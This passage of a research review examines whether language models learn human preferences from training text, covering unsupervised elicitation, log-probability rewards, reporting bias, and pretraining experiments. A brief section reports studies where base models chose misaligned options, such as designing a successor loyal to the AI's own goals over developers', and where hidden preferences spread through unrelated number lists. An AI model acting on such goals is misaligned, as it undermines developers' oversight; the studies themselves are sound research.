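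The team also tried the method on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's own training data. A reward model trained on ICM's labels averaged 79 percent on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. One trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average, and clearly better on two difficult parts of the test. When the researchers used each reward model to train an assistant, the two assistants scored about the same overall. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. But these scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they don't show which assistant people would prefer.

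### One example with a random label

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, including Fabien Roger, who also worked on the original study, tried to reproduce these results in January 2026 and found that much of the algorithm was unnecessary. They showed the base model a single Alpaca comparison with a randomly chosen label, then asked it about a new pair. The model was significantly more accurate than with no example, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of what it achieved with correctly labeled examples.

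The random label probably taught the model what kind of question it was answering, but it can't have taught the model what people like. Using a random label therefore largely avoids the choice between confusing a base model and revealing the preference being tested. The near-equal results suggest that correct labels added very little.

Part of the original failure came from a formatting mistake. The prompts ended with a space, which Llama's tokenizer normally attaches to the start of the next word. Given "The capital of France is" with a trailing space, the model tended to continue with a number. Removing the space helped a little when the prompt had no examples and more when it had examples with random labels.

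This also weakens one of Wen and colleagues' arguments against contamination. They couldn't inspect Llama's training data, but took its near-random performance without examples as a sign that it hadn't memorised the answers. A model that had memorised them could fail in the same way if it didn't recognise the question. Contamination is less likely in their experiment with Claude, because they say its pretraining text didn't include the pairs they used.

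A second simple technique made the model's answers consistent. For each Alpaca pair, Shrivastava and colleagues asked the model whether A was better than B and whether B was better than A. They labelled as true whichever claim the model rated more likely to be true, which cancels a general tendency to answer "True". Training the model on its own corrected answers, with no examples, almost matched training on the real labels.

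ICM was hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent and then fell to about 46 percent before the program had labelled all 256 items. A researcher with no human labels wouldn't know when to stop. The original team confirmed that the settings were the same, and other researchers reported similar trouble. This casts doubt on the algorithm but little on the model's ability to judge the pairs, since the simpler methods worked.

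When the training set grew from 2,000 items to about 30,000, models trained on human ratings improved by about ten percentage points. The unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of ratings mainly brings out what the model has already learned, while training on a large set adds something new.

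### A reward recovered from the logits

A second approach compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two answers instead of asking it for a verdict. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that every model trained to predict text already contains a reward model. Their argument uses inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring what someone values from their behaviour. Here the behaviour is writing, and each token is an action.

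Let f(s, a) be the logit of token a after the text s, and let π(a | s) be its probability. Define the value of being at s as

V(s) = α log Σ_b exp(f(s, b)/α)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and α is the temperature. The softmax formula then gives f(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s). Li and colleagues treat the logit as the worth of choosing a token, including everything that might follow it. To find the reward for that token alone, they subtract the value of the text s′ that results from adding it:

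r(s, a) = f(s, a) − V(s′) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When we add up the rewards for a whole answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. The value after the last token is set to zero, which leaves

r(answer) = α log π(answer | request) + V(request)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so the reward is higher for whichever answer the model is more likely to write. With this reward and α = 1, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that if the model is three times as likely to write one answer as the other, 75 percent of people will prefer that answer.

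This works only if people write good answers more often than bad ones, and in the right proportion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, states the assumption that the training text consists of nearly optimal demonstrations by experts. Internet text fits this assumption poorly because it contains falsehoods and buggy code. As with random utility, the mathematics lets us call log-probabilities rewards but doesn't show that they measure what readers value.

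Li and colleagues also prove that the predicted share of people who prefer an answer differs from the true share by at most αHε/2. Here H is the length of the answer in tokens, and ε is the largest gap, at any token, between the model's log-probability and that of an ideal writer. This guarantees very little for answers of ordinary length. For an answer of 500 tokens with α = 1, the limit is below 100 percent only if ε is less than 0.004, so the model must match the ideal writer's probabilities to within about 0.4 percent at every token.

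Length is a more practical problem. Suppose a model gives each token a probability of one half. An answer of 50 tokens is then 2⁵⁰ times as probable as one of 100 tokens, and the formula predicts that almost everyone will prefer the shorter one. Askell and colleagues avoided much of this problem by dividing the answer's probability given the request by its probability without the request. The log-probability also favours predictable writing. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this a triviality bias and tries to correct it by comparing a general model with one trained on high-quality text of the relevant kind.

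Despite these problems, the reward did well in Li and colleagues' experiments. On RM-Bench, a test of chat, mathematics, code and safety, it chose the better answer 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the best of four conventional reward models. It did best in safety (91.2 percent) and chat (84.7 percent), but reached only 53.2 percent in code.

But the model behind these figures, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had been through post-training. Li and colleagues point out that one common post-training technique, direct preference optimization, leaves an implicit reward in the model it trains. We therefore can't tell from their result what the pretraining text contributed. Running the same benchmark on the base version of Qwen would be a simple way to find out.

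Another experiment used the reward to train a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and raised its average score on five tests from 33.0 to 38.8 percent. Wen and colleagues note that Qwen models have improved on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, so this gain is weak evidence that the reward was informative.

### Whose preferences the model recognises

The question in Alpaca is which answer is more helpful and harmless, and people broadly agree about that. Advice columns, reviews, teachers' comments and forum arguments are full of complaints about answers that are rude, evasive or irrelevant. A model could learn these standards from such text without learning what a particular group wants.

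*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) applied ICM to groups. One test sorted preferences into four types, including a preference for direct, concise answers and a preference for empathetic conversation. The model picked the preferred answer 78.7 percent of the time when its examples had labels that ICM had inferred for each type, and 79.2 percent of the time when the same examples had true labels.

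The results were less consistent for survey questions about politics and society. ICM's labels matched real ones on average, and they considerably improved predictions of opinions in Turkey and Jordan. But they brought no significant gain for Nigeria, Russia or American political independents, and accuracy fell for Brazil. Mahbub and colleagues suspect that pretraining text represents some populations poorly. A base model inferred the labels, but a post-trained chat model made the final predictions, so the scores don't reflect text training alone.

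Unlike with Alpaca, the quality of the examples mattered here. When the researchers scrambled ICM's labels to make them less coherent while keeping the same share correct, accuracy on both sets of survey questions fell by about eight points. This is probably because a model already has a default standard for helpful answers and only needs examples to show it the task, whereas answering for a particular group requires examples that together indicate that group's views.

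Some of the success on Alpaca may also come from shallow cues. If raters tend to choose longer or more neatly organised answers, a model could match their choices using length or layout alone. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Shrivastava and colleagues compared their results with a rule such as "choose the longer answer". If that rule also scored in the high sixties, 68 percent would be weak evidence that the model understands helpfulness. A better test would use pairs matched for length and style, or pairs in which the less polished answer is more useful.

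Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were favourable in a related way, because no common feature stood out to the model more than the right answer did. A follow-up by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, introduced harder datasets and found that no technique reliably did well on them. The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), cautions that standard preference datasets probably make such methods look better than they would be in real use.

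### From knowing what people value to acting on it

If ordinary text teaches a model what people value, it may be easier to build AI systems that act on those values. Matthew Barnett argued for a version of this in his 2023 essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The essay challenged Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had long warned that advanced AI would be hard to control.

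Barnett argues that MIRI had treated it as a major difficulty to obtain a function that people could use to rate how good any outcome is, because human values are complex. He distinguishes this from building a system that merely understands human values, which might lie about what it knows or say nothing. He doesn't claim that MIRI expected AI systems to misunderstand those values. GPT-4 seemed to judge everyday moral questions about as well as an ordinary person when asked, so he concluded that obtaining such a function had turned out easier than MIRI expected.

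Some critics replied that getting an AI to understand ethics was never supposed to be the hard part. They worried about whether a powerful system would be motivated by that understanding. Others objected that an approximate account of human values may be good enough for ordinary questions but fail once a system far more capable than people pursues it single-mindedly. Barnett answers that we probably don't need a perfect account of human values to survive advanced AI.

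Research on written answers partly supports both sides. A reward model is a limited version of the function Barnett describes, since it gives each answer a usable score. Wen and colleagues obtained one without human ratings and used it to train an assistant, so at least some of what Claude had learned from text could guide its behaviour. But this required a separate round of training. In 2021, Anthropic's models could recognise honest answers but still made things up in conversation.

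The reward from logits illustrates the critics' concern about optimisation. Log-probability can be a reasonable way to choose between two answers that people have already written, but a model trained to maximise it tends to drift towards trivial text. A score that ranks ordinary answers well may therefore still be unsafe to optimise. Wen and colleagues reported no such breakdown over 250,000 training episodes, but their chat assistant was answering ordinary requests, a much milder case than the one that worries the critics.

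## What can text about choices teach a model, and is such text needed?

Text about choices can teach a model which options people praise, but it is a poor record of how often people choose them. For gambles and delayed payments, a model may not need such text. Researchers have predicted human choices from the internal representations of a small model trained only on equations, although they had to fit the last step of the prediction to human choices. Equations can't teach a model that hotel guests like a harbour view, so text is the most likely source of most everyday preferences.

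### From sentences to a higher probability of "best"

When people write about choices, they report what they chose, explain why, praise or regret the result, advise others, or publish research on what people choose. Here is an invented example of each, about a flat's distance from the station.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Report | We took the flat by the station. |
| Reason | We took it because the short walk was best for the children. |
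| Regret | The long walk was the worst thing about that flat. |
| Advice | If you commute, a short walk is best. |
| Research finding | Most tenants in the survey chose the shorter walk. |

Suppose a small corpus contains the phrase "the short walk was" 20 times and "the long walk was" 10 times. "Best" follows the first phrase six times and the second phrase once. Let p be the model's current probability for "best" after the first phrase. Each time "best" comes next, training pushes its logit up in proportion to 1 − p. Each time another word comes next, training pushes it down in proportion to p. Over all 20 sentences the push is proportional to

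6(1 − p) − 14p = 6 − 20p

The push is positive until p reaches 0.30, so the probability settles there. For the long walk, the push is 1 − 10p, so the probability settles at 0.10. Counterfactual prompting would show that the model favours the short walk, even though no sentence in the corpus compares two flats.

A table of word counts could do the same for these two phrases. A network can also rate flats it has never read about, because it calculates probabilities instead of storing one for every phrase. It calculates each word's logit from two lists of numbers, one computed from the text so far and one belonging to the word. Similar descriptions produce similar lists, so praise for a ten-minute walk also makes "best" more likely after a description of a twelve-minute walk. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "best" and "ideal", also end up with similar lists.

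This sharing may also let a model learn from plain reports of choices. "We took the flat by the station" contains no praise, but people tend to praise what they choose. A model that has learned this pattern can give praise a higher probability after descriptions of the kind of flat people take.

### What people leave out

The corpus above would mislead a model if satisfied tenants rarely wrote anything. Suppose 900 of 1,000 tenants chose the near flat, and each tenant who writes calls their flat either the best or the worst.

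| Tenants | Number | Share who write | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near flat, pleased | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Near flat, displeased | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Far flat, pleased | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Far flat, displeased | 70 | 10% | 7 |

A tenant who is pleased with a short walk to the station has little to write about, while one who has come to love a forty-minute walk has more to say. If every tenant wrote, "best" would follow the near flat 78 percent of the time and the far flat 30 percent of the time. At these rates of writing, the figures are 26 percent for the near flat and 68 percent for the far one. A model that predicted the sentences perfectly would therefore give "best" a higher probability after the far flat, even though nine tenants in ten turned that flat down.

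The distortion comes from which tenants write about each flat. Suppose instead that 1 percent of all near-flat tenants and half of all far-flat tenants wrote, whether pleased or not. The far flat would then have more than five times as many sentences, but "best" would still follow the near flat 78 percent of the time and the far flat 30 percent. A test that compares the verdicts after each option can therefore still work when there is little text about the popular option, but a test of which option people took can't, because the model would have read mostly about the far flat.

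Reporting bias is the gap between what happens and what people write down. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that people who write image captions systematically leave out certain types of information, and that models trained on those captions did poorly at the kinds of reasoning that need it. Caption writers included more of this information when given different instructions. The study didn't test preferences, and reporting bias may be less of a problem for them, because people write reviews to say whether something was good. But reviewers still choose which experiences to review.

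The reasons people give for their choices can mislead a model in another way. Someone who chose a flat to be near an old friend may tell colleagues that it was good value. If many people do this, a model will give price more weight than it had in their decisions, even if the model correctly learns which flats they chose.

The people who write are also an unusual group. *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (Chu, Andreas and colleagues, 2023) adapted language models to online news, television or radio. The adapted models could predict how people who used the same media answered survey questions about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, and they did better for people who followed the media closely. A model can learn the opinions of a particular audience from the text that audience consumes, but its predictions will be less accurate for people who read and watch little.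 The results don't show whether the media shaped those opinions or people chose media that already agreed with them.

### Predictions that make people too rational

If people describe their decisions as more sensible than they were, a model trained on those descriptions should overestimate how sensibly people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that models made this kind of error, but only when they reasoned before answering.

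The researchers used 9,831 problems from choices13k, a large collection of human choices between gambles. Each problem has an answer that maximises expected value. In spring 2024 they asked five post-trained models to predict what a person would choose. The table gives correlations, with a dash where the researchers skipped a test to save money.

| Predictions by | With expected value, direct answer | With expected value, after reasoning | With people's choices, direct answer | With people's choices, after reasoning |
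|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 | – | 0.58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with expected value. The published figures imply that most people chose the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74 percent of problems. After reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose that gamble about 97 percent of the time.

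Liu and colleagues suggest that edited text may be part of the cause. Books and news articles go through rounds of revision that remove mistakes and bad arguments, so they rarely show people at their least logical. Liu and colleagues didn't test this by changing the training text. The reasoning itself is another possible cause, because a model that writes out both expected values has a strong hint about which gamble to name, whatever it learned about people. The direct answers fit this explanation, since they followed expected value less closely than people's choices did. GPT-4-Turbo's direct answers looked like a mixture of sensible weighing and ignoring the probabilities altogether.

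When researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions were less rational than those it made for people, and closer to what people had actually chosen. This small result counts against the idea that the models were only doing arithmetic, because the predictions depended on who was choosing. GPT-4o could produce less rational choices, but it didn't predict them for people.

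People make a similar mistake about one another. Liu and colleagues cite research in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than they were. A model trained on text about what people expect of each other might reproduce those expectations instead of how people actually behave. To check this, researchers could ask people to predict others' answers to the same 9,831 problems and compare their errors with the models' errors. Liu and colleagues list the lack of such data as a limitation.

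Later work has tried to correct the models' predictions. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, used outcome-based rewards to train models to write out reasoning that explains human choices between gambles. This extra training might produce a better predictor, but it can't show what the model had already learned from ordinary text.

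### Knowing how often people do things

A corpus can contain many reports of choices without showing how often people make each one. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can reproduce these frequencies, using questions drawn from ten large American datasets on subjects including spending, exercise, drug use, education and jobs. One question is "Has a person aged 16 ever used marijuana?" The researchers compare the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the shares in a national survey. For closed models, they estimate the probabilities by repeating the question and counting the answers.

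The models performed poorly overall, and the researchers conclude that language models don't seem to absorb real-world statistics naturally. They contrast this conclusion with the view of OpenAI's Sam Altman that humanity has found a universal way to approximate distributions.

Statistical theory gives one reason for caution. Suppose a quantity varies smoothly with d characteristics of a person, and a researcher estimates it from n people without knowing anything else about its shape. In the result that Plečko and colleagues cite, the error of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to

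n^(−1/(2 + d))

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(2 + d) times as many people, which is eight times for one characteristic, 128 times for five, and 4,096 times for ten. A model that is accurate about how many Americans rent may thus be inaccurate about renters of a certain age, income, education and state. But the theorem doesn't set a firm limit on language models, because training text isn't a random sample of people and includes statistics that others have already calculated.

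Some of the failure may also come from the questions. A post-trained model that always answers "no" when asked about a 16-year-old may be giving its best guess about one person, and counting its answers would then understate what it knows about the whole group. Most language models also did badly on the spending survey that Saxena and colleagues used. Neither result rules out that a model knows which option most people favour, because it can identify that option and still be far off about the size of the majority.

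### Stochastic parrots and rates of exchange

Bender and colleagues gave the best-known sceptical account of language models in 2021, calling them "stochastic parrots" that reproduce statistical patterns of text. Abdel Haq and colleagues apply this objection to choices between lives. On this view, a model picks whichever story sounds more like a positive description of a life. It would rank winning the lottery above being assaulted, but wouldn't have learned how much of one good thing people would give up for another.

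Their reply is that the parrot account gives no reason to expect accurate trade-offs. Imagine that a model scores each life by the formula

score = a × ln(income) + b × age at death

One more year of life then raises the score about as much as increasing income by a fraction b/a. If a is 2 and b is 0.04, a year is worth about a 2 percent increase in income.

A crude detector of cheerful stories would also have an a and a b, because any score that responds to both money and age implies a rate of exchange between them. That rate might value a year of life at 20 percent of income or at 0.2 percent. So a model's answers are not evidence against the parrot account merely because they imply a rate, but they are if that rate is close to the human one. GPT-5.4 matched the human rate well for whole life stories and less well for longevity alone.

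The survey's design also supports the reply, because changing the age at death from 67 to 87 leaves every adjective in a story as it was. A model that responds to the change therefore isn't just responding to the story's tone. The sentence about hardship at work, however, adds unpleasant words as well as an unpleasant fact. A version that described the same hardship cheerfully would help separate the two.

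None of this answers the broader objection that a model reproducing human trade-offs is still reproducing patterns in text. But the trade-offs may themselves be patterns in text. People write about turning down promotions to see their children, and about what they would have paid for another year with a parent. If a model can work out from thousands of such passages how much of one thing people would give up for another, it follows the statistics of language and also contains information about what people value. The objection then shows only that the model need not value anything itself, and Abdel Haq and colleagues don't claim that it does.

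### Why behaviour alone can't reveal a preference

Text may even contain something that a complete record of behaviour lacks. Take the random utility formula for two options,

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_B − u_A)/τ))

where the u's are the chooser's values and τ sets how noisy the choices are. Now reverse the order of the values and make τ negative. The two minus signs cancel, so every probability stays the same. The first version describes someone who wants B and usually manages to choose it. The second describes someone who wants A and usually gets it wrong. No number of observed choices can decide between them, because they predict the same choices.

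A person's choices alone don't show whether they wanted the outcome or were trying to avoid it and failed. Deciding between the two requires a further assumption, which the online essay *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* calls a normative assumption. The essay considers a game that Garry Kasparov won against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. According to the essay, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it would be ridiculous to suggest that Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake. The essay agrees, but adds that a parent playing a young child may well try to lose and fail. The moves could be the same in both games, so an observer needs to know about parents, children and prize money to tell which player was trying to win.

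People often write about how their actions relate to their goals, including when the two didn't match. They say that they pressed the wrong button, let a child win, or took a job they didn't want because they needed the money. In the essay's example, GPT-3 was told about a poor move by Kasparov in a match for $700,000 and answered that he wanted to win. When told that he made the same move against his young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about encouraging her.

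Liu and colleagues ran a larger test of the same ability. They described 47 decisions in which someone picked one group of sweets over others, and asked models how strongly each decision showed that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others together shows a stronger liking than taking it when nothing else is on offer. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking correlated with people's at 0.97. In a version with electric shocks instead of sweets, the correlation was 0.87. Without reasoning, the correlations were 0.65 for sweets and 0.51 for shocks.

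People and models reach these rankings by assuming that others choose sensibly. This assumption helps them work out what someone wants, but it also leads to the overly rational predictions about gambles. A model could therefore interpret choices as people do and still predict them poorly.

One reader of the essay objected that sentences of the form "she did this, so she must want that" are fairly rare, and often wrong, because people find their goals hard to put into words. Another reader repeated the Kasparov questions on two versions of GPT-3. The version trained on human feedback gave sensible answers, while the original gave a wide range of unhelpful ones. The original may have lacked the assumptions or failed to treat the prompt as a question, as base models often do. The essay also warns that a system could use a phrase such as "human flourishing" fluently and still mean something different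 by it.

### A model trained only on arithmetic

If a model could match human choices without training on text about them, a language model's match would be weaker evidence that it had learned from such text. *Language Models Trained to Do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) describes such a model, Arithmetic-GPT, which has about 10 million parameters. Its training data consisted entirely of one million equations, such as 0.5*100=+50, in which it learned to predict the next token. Its vocabulary of 320 tokens consists of numbers, arithmetic signs and a few special markers.

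The researchers chose arithmetic because a perfectly rational person would need it to choose between options. That person would compare a sure $16 with a gamble that pays $1 with probability 0.6 and $40 with probability 0.4 by calculating that the gamble is worth $16.60 on average. They would compare $5 today with $10 in four days by reducing the $10 a little for each day of waiting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, the $10 is worth 10 × 0.99⁴, or about $9.61, today.

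Zhu and colleagues trained separate copies on four sets of equations. In the uniform set, every probability from 0 to 1 and every amount from 0 to 300 was equally likely. The ecological set copied the frequencies of probabilities and amounts in real life. About 60 percent of its probabilities are below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20 percent in the uniform set, and small amounts are much more common than large ones. The other two sets were scrambled versions of these, without reliable answers. (The paper's main text says that half the answers had the wrong sign, while a note to its results says that the researchers removed the answers and randomised the signs.)

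Arithmetic-GPT completes equations with numbers, so it can't choose between gambles itself. To predict human choices, the researchers froze the trained network and gave it the sums for option A, for option B and for the difference between them. They recorded the network's 320 internal numbers for each sum, then fitted a logistic regression, a formula that predicted the share of people choosing each option from these numbers. The regression had up to 960 adjustable weights, which the researchers set using the human choices they wanted to explain.

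The table shows how much of the variation in human choices each method accounted for. Where there are two figures, the first comes from fitting all the data and the second from predicting problems the researchers had held back.

| Method | Gambles (choices13k) | Gambles (cpc18) | Delayed payments (gershman20) | Delayed payments (agrawal23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological | 70.8% / 57.7% | 65.5% / 51.7% | 67.8% / 57.1% | 95.5% / 83.7% |
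| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform | 69.3% / 56.4% | 63.2% / 46.3% | 64.0% / 56.7% | 96.1% / 81.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, ecological, scrambled | 61.4% / 38.5% | 33.8% / 33.6% | 60.7% / 55.3% | 80.1% / 68.3% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, uniform, scrambled | 57.5% / 38.5% | 37.9% / 21.9% | 59.8% / 51.1% | 81.1% / 54.0% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, untrained | 21.0% / 33.1% | 28.4% / 23.5% | 10.8% / 15.3% | 21.1% / 50.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, fitted readout | 66.2% / 54.0% | 55.7% / 35.0% | 66.5% / 52.7% | 98.0% / 89.9% |
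| Llama 3 70B Instruct, its own choices | 14.2% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| Standard psychological theory | 51.5% | 54.2% | 53.4% | 36.1% |
| Network trained on human choices | 82.7% / 62.3% | 97.8% / 50.3% | 60.6% / 58.7% | 94.0% / 84.9% |

The standard theory for gambles is prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains and people misjudge probabilities. For delayed payments, the standard theory is hyperbolic discounting, in which a payment's value falls fastest early in the delay.

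The second figures, for held-back problems, are the better guide because a formula with hundreds of weights can fit quirks in the data used to set those weights. On these problems, Arithmetic-GPT's lead over the standard theories is small in two of the four datasets (57.7 versus 51.5 percent and 57.1 versus 53.4 percent), disappears in cpc18, and remains very large in agrawal23.

Even a network with random weights accounted for a third of the variation on choices13k and half of it on agrawal23. It had learned nothing about gambles, so its success came from the readout, which can extract useful information about the problem from almost any network that receives the numbers. Training on correct equations raised the figure on choices13k from 33.1 to 57.7 percent, while scrambled equations raised it only to 38.5 percent. Learning correct arithmetic therefore helped, but most of the raw percentage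 shouldn't count as evidence of human-like choice.

The result for Llama 3 depended heavily on the readout. When the researchers asked this post-trained model to choose between the options in choices13k, its probabilities accounted for 14.2 percent of the variation in people's choices. A readout fitted to its internal numbers accounted for 66.2 percent, or 54.0 percent on held-back problems. So a network can contain the information needed to predict human choices without using it to make its own.

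One result doesn't depend on fitting anything to human choices. Zhu and colleagues reduced the model's internal numbers for each probability to a single value and plotted it against the true probability. In the copy trained on ecological equations, the values were close together for probabilities near one half and further apart for those near 0 and 1. Prospect theory uses a similar curve for human judgement. The curve's shape parameter was 0.58 for the network, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 in a classic study of people. Losses also weighed 1.4 times as much as gains, compared with about 2.25 times in people. The other training sets and Llama 3 produced less human-like curves.

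The human-like curves may come from how often each number appeared in training, since a network that often sees very high and very low probabilities gets more training in telling them apart. But the researchers based the frequencies of probabilities on English phrases such as "likely" and "unlikely", and the frequencies of amounts on withdrawals from British bank accounts. So the ecological equations reflected human language and behavior, even though they described no choices. The readout worked nearly as well with the uniform equations, which were not based on human data.

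Cutting the training set from a million equations to 10,000 still left the result for choices13k at 57.7 percent, but shrinking the network to 30,000 parameters reduced it to about 30 percent.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that people's departures from rational choice may come mainly from errors in calculation, and that a language model's biases may not depend on natural language. This is plausible for choices that consist entirely of numbers. It doesn't extend to the harbour view or the folk musician's life, because nothing can be calculated until someone has said what a view or a happy marriage is worth. Their experiment is most useful as a control. If a readout fitted to a large model predicts choices between gambles, researchers should check whether a network trained only on arithmetic predicts them equally well.

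### Adding and removing documents

The most direct way to find out what training text teaches a model is to change the text and measure the result. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Alignment Pretraining*, though their documents described how AI systems behave rather than what people choose. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, about 1 percent of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI chose one of two options and had reasons to avoid the other.

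The researchers then asked the base models to act as an AI assistant and choose between two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The second choice counts as misaligned. The table gives the share of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt and both orders of the options.

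| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that descriptions of choices can change what a base model chooses, without any preference labels. The documents didn't have to cover the particular question, since the good examples also worked on questions the researchers had left out.

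The bad examples had much less effect, and none on the held-out questions. Ordinary text may already contain so many stories about dangerous AI that more of them add little. The good examples may also have taught a simple rule that works on nearly every question, such as choosing the more responsible-sounding action. Training on documents that show more of people's dull or selfish choices would be a harder test, because no such rule would predict those choices.

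The experiment provides limited evidence about human preferences for two reasons. Post-trained models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the documents, so the text may reflect preferences those models learned from human ratings. The prompts were also about an AI assistant, and a model could learn how that character behaves without changing its predictions about anyone else.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* studies a preference more like those people have. The researchers had a model write documents presenting one animal, such as the bear, as the one people love most. They trained small base models on these documents and tested them with unfinished sentences about favourite animals. First-person statements of the preference gave the trained model a stronger preference than third-person ones. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning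 made little difference.

The same study shows that a preference can spread through text that never mentions it. The researchers trained a "teacher" model to favour an animal and had it write lists of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the lists. When both started as copies of the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any student in the comparison group did, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had processed their pretraining text in a different order, 19 percent of students beat the whole comparison group, and their median gain was only 0.8 points.

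In three versions of Pythia, random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect. When a model is trained on text written by another model, filtering out every sentence about a preference might therefore not remove the preference, at least when the two models are closely related.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the mix of Republican and Democratic opinions in the last stage of post-training. When that stage was a second round of supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example texts, a nearly even mix removed any earlier lean to either side, however strong. With other combinations of training methods, removing a stronger lean required a larger share of opposing opinions.

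Removing text may be less reliable than adding it. *Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed pretraining documents about particular facts. Both changes had consistent effects on what the models learned, but some models failed to learn a fact after reading more about it, and others learned a fact after the researchers had removed the documents about it. Preferences are probably harder to remove than facts. Tice and colleagues could find text about AI with a list of words, which flagged 9.3 percent of their pretraining documents, but no list would catch every remark in a novel or news story that shows what someone wanted.

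None of these experiments removed people's accounts of their ordinary choices from the training data and then compared the model's choices with people's. A more practical test would use a product feature that nobody has written about. Researchers could describe the feature to several hundred people and record what they would pay for it. They could then train one copy of a base model only on what buyers chose, another only on buyers' reasons, and a third only on their regrets. Comparing each copy's choices with the human ones would show which kind of text teaches a preference, and how far selective or dishonest writing can move a model's choices away from people's.

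## Do human-like choices come from the text stage or from later training?

Both stages contribute. When the prompt includes what a person did earlier in the experiment, base models predict that person's responses better than post-trained models do. Without that record, post-trained models are more often the better predictors, at least for lotteries and simple games. Post-training also seems to change the strength of a model's human-like biases more than it changes which biases the model has.

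### Psych-201 before and after post-training

The largest comparison of the two stages uses Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses in plain-English transcripts. Binz and colleagues built it by inviting researchers to contribute data from their experiments. The team gave the transcripts to base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and the fully open Olmo family, and measured how much probability each model gave to what the person did.

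Their measure is the negative log-likelihood. If a model gives the person's response a probability of p, its score for that response is

−ln p

A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Lower averages mean better predictions.

Post-trained models had worse averages than their base versions in almost every pair. The differences, measured as Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores), were 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training in reasoning and 0.07 for training to handle images. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, so these differences are small but consistent. The main results come from plain transcripts without the markers normally used with chat models, but this format doesn't explain the differences, because adding the markers made the instruction-tuned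 models' predictions worse.

With each generation of Qwen, the instruction-tuned models have fallen further behind their base models at predicting people. The gap was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so the newer assistants aren't necessarily worse at predicting people than older ones.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training made predictions worse in every area of psychology they examined, most of all in reasoning and language tasks. They suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts people use when they reason, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

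Much of Psych-201 has little to do with preference. By the paper's labels, only about a quarter of the 110 or so newly added experiments concern risky choices, delayed payments or economic games. The largest group studies learning from rewards, where a choice often reflects what someone has learned about the options rather than what they value.

### Overconfidence is only part of the problem

A post-trained model might score badly just because its probabilities are too extreme, even if it favours the option that most people choose. Suppose 70 percent of people choose option B. A model that gives B a probability of 0.7 has an average score of 0.61, where lower is better. A model that gives B a probability of 0.99 has an average score of 1.39, twice the 0.69 it would get by treating the options as equally likely.

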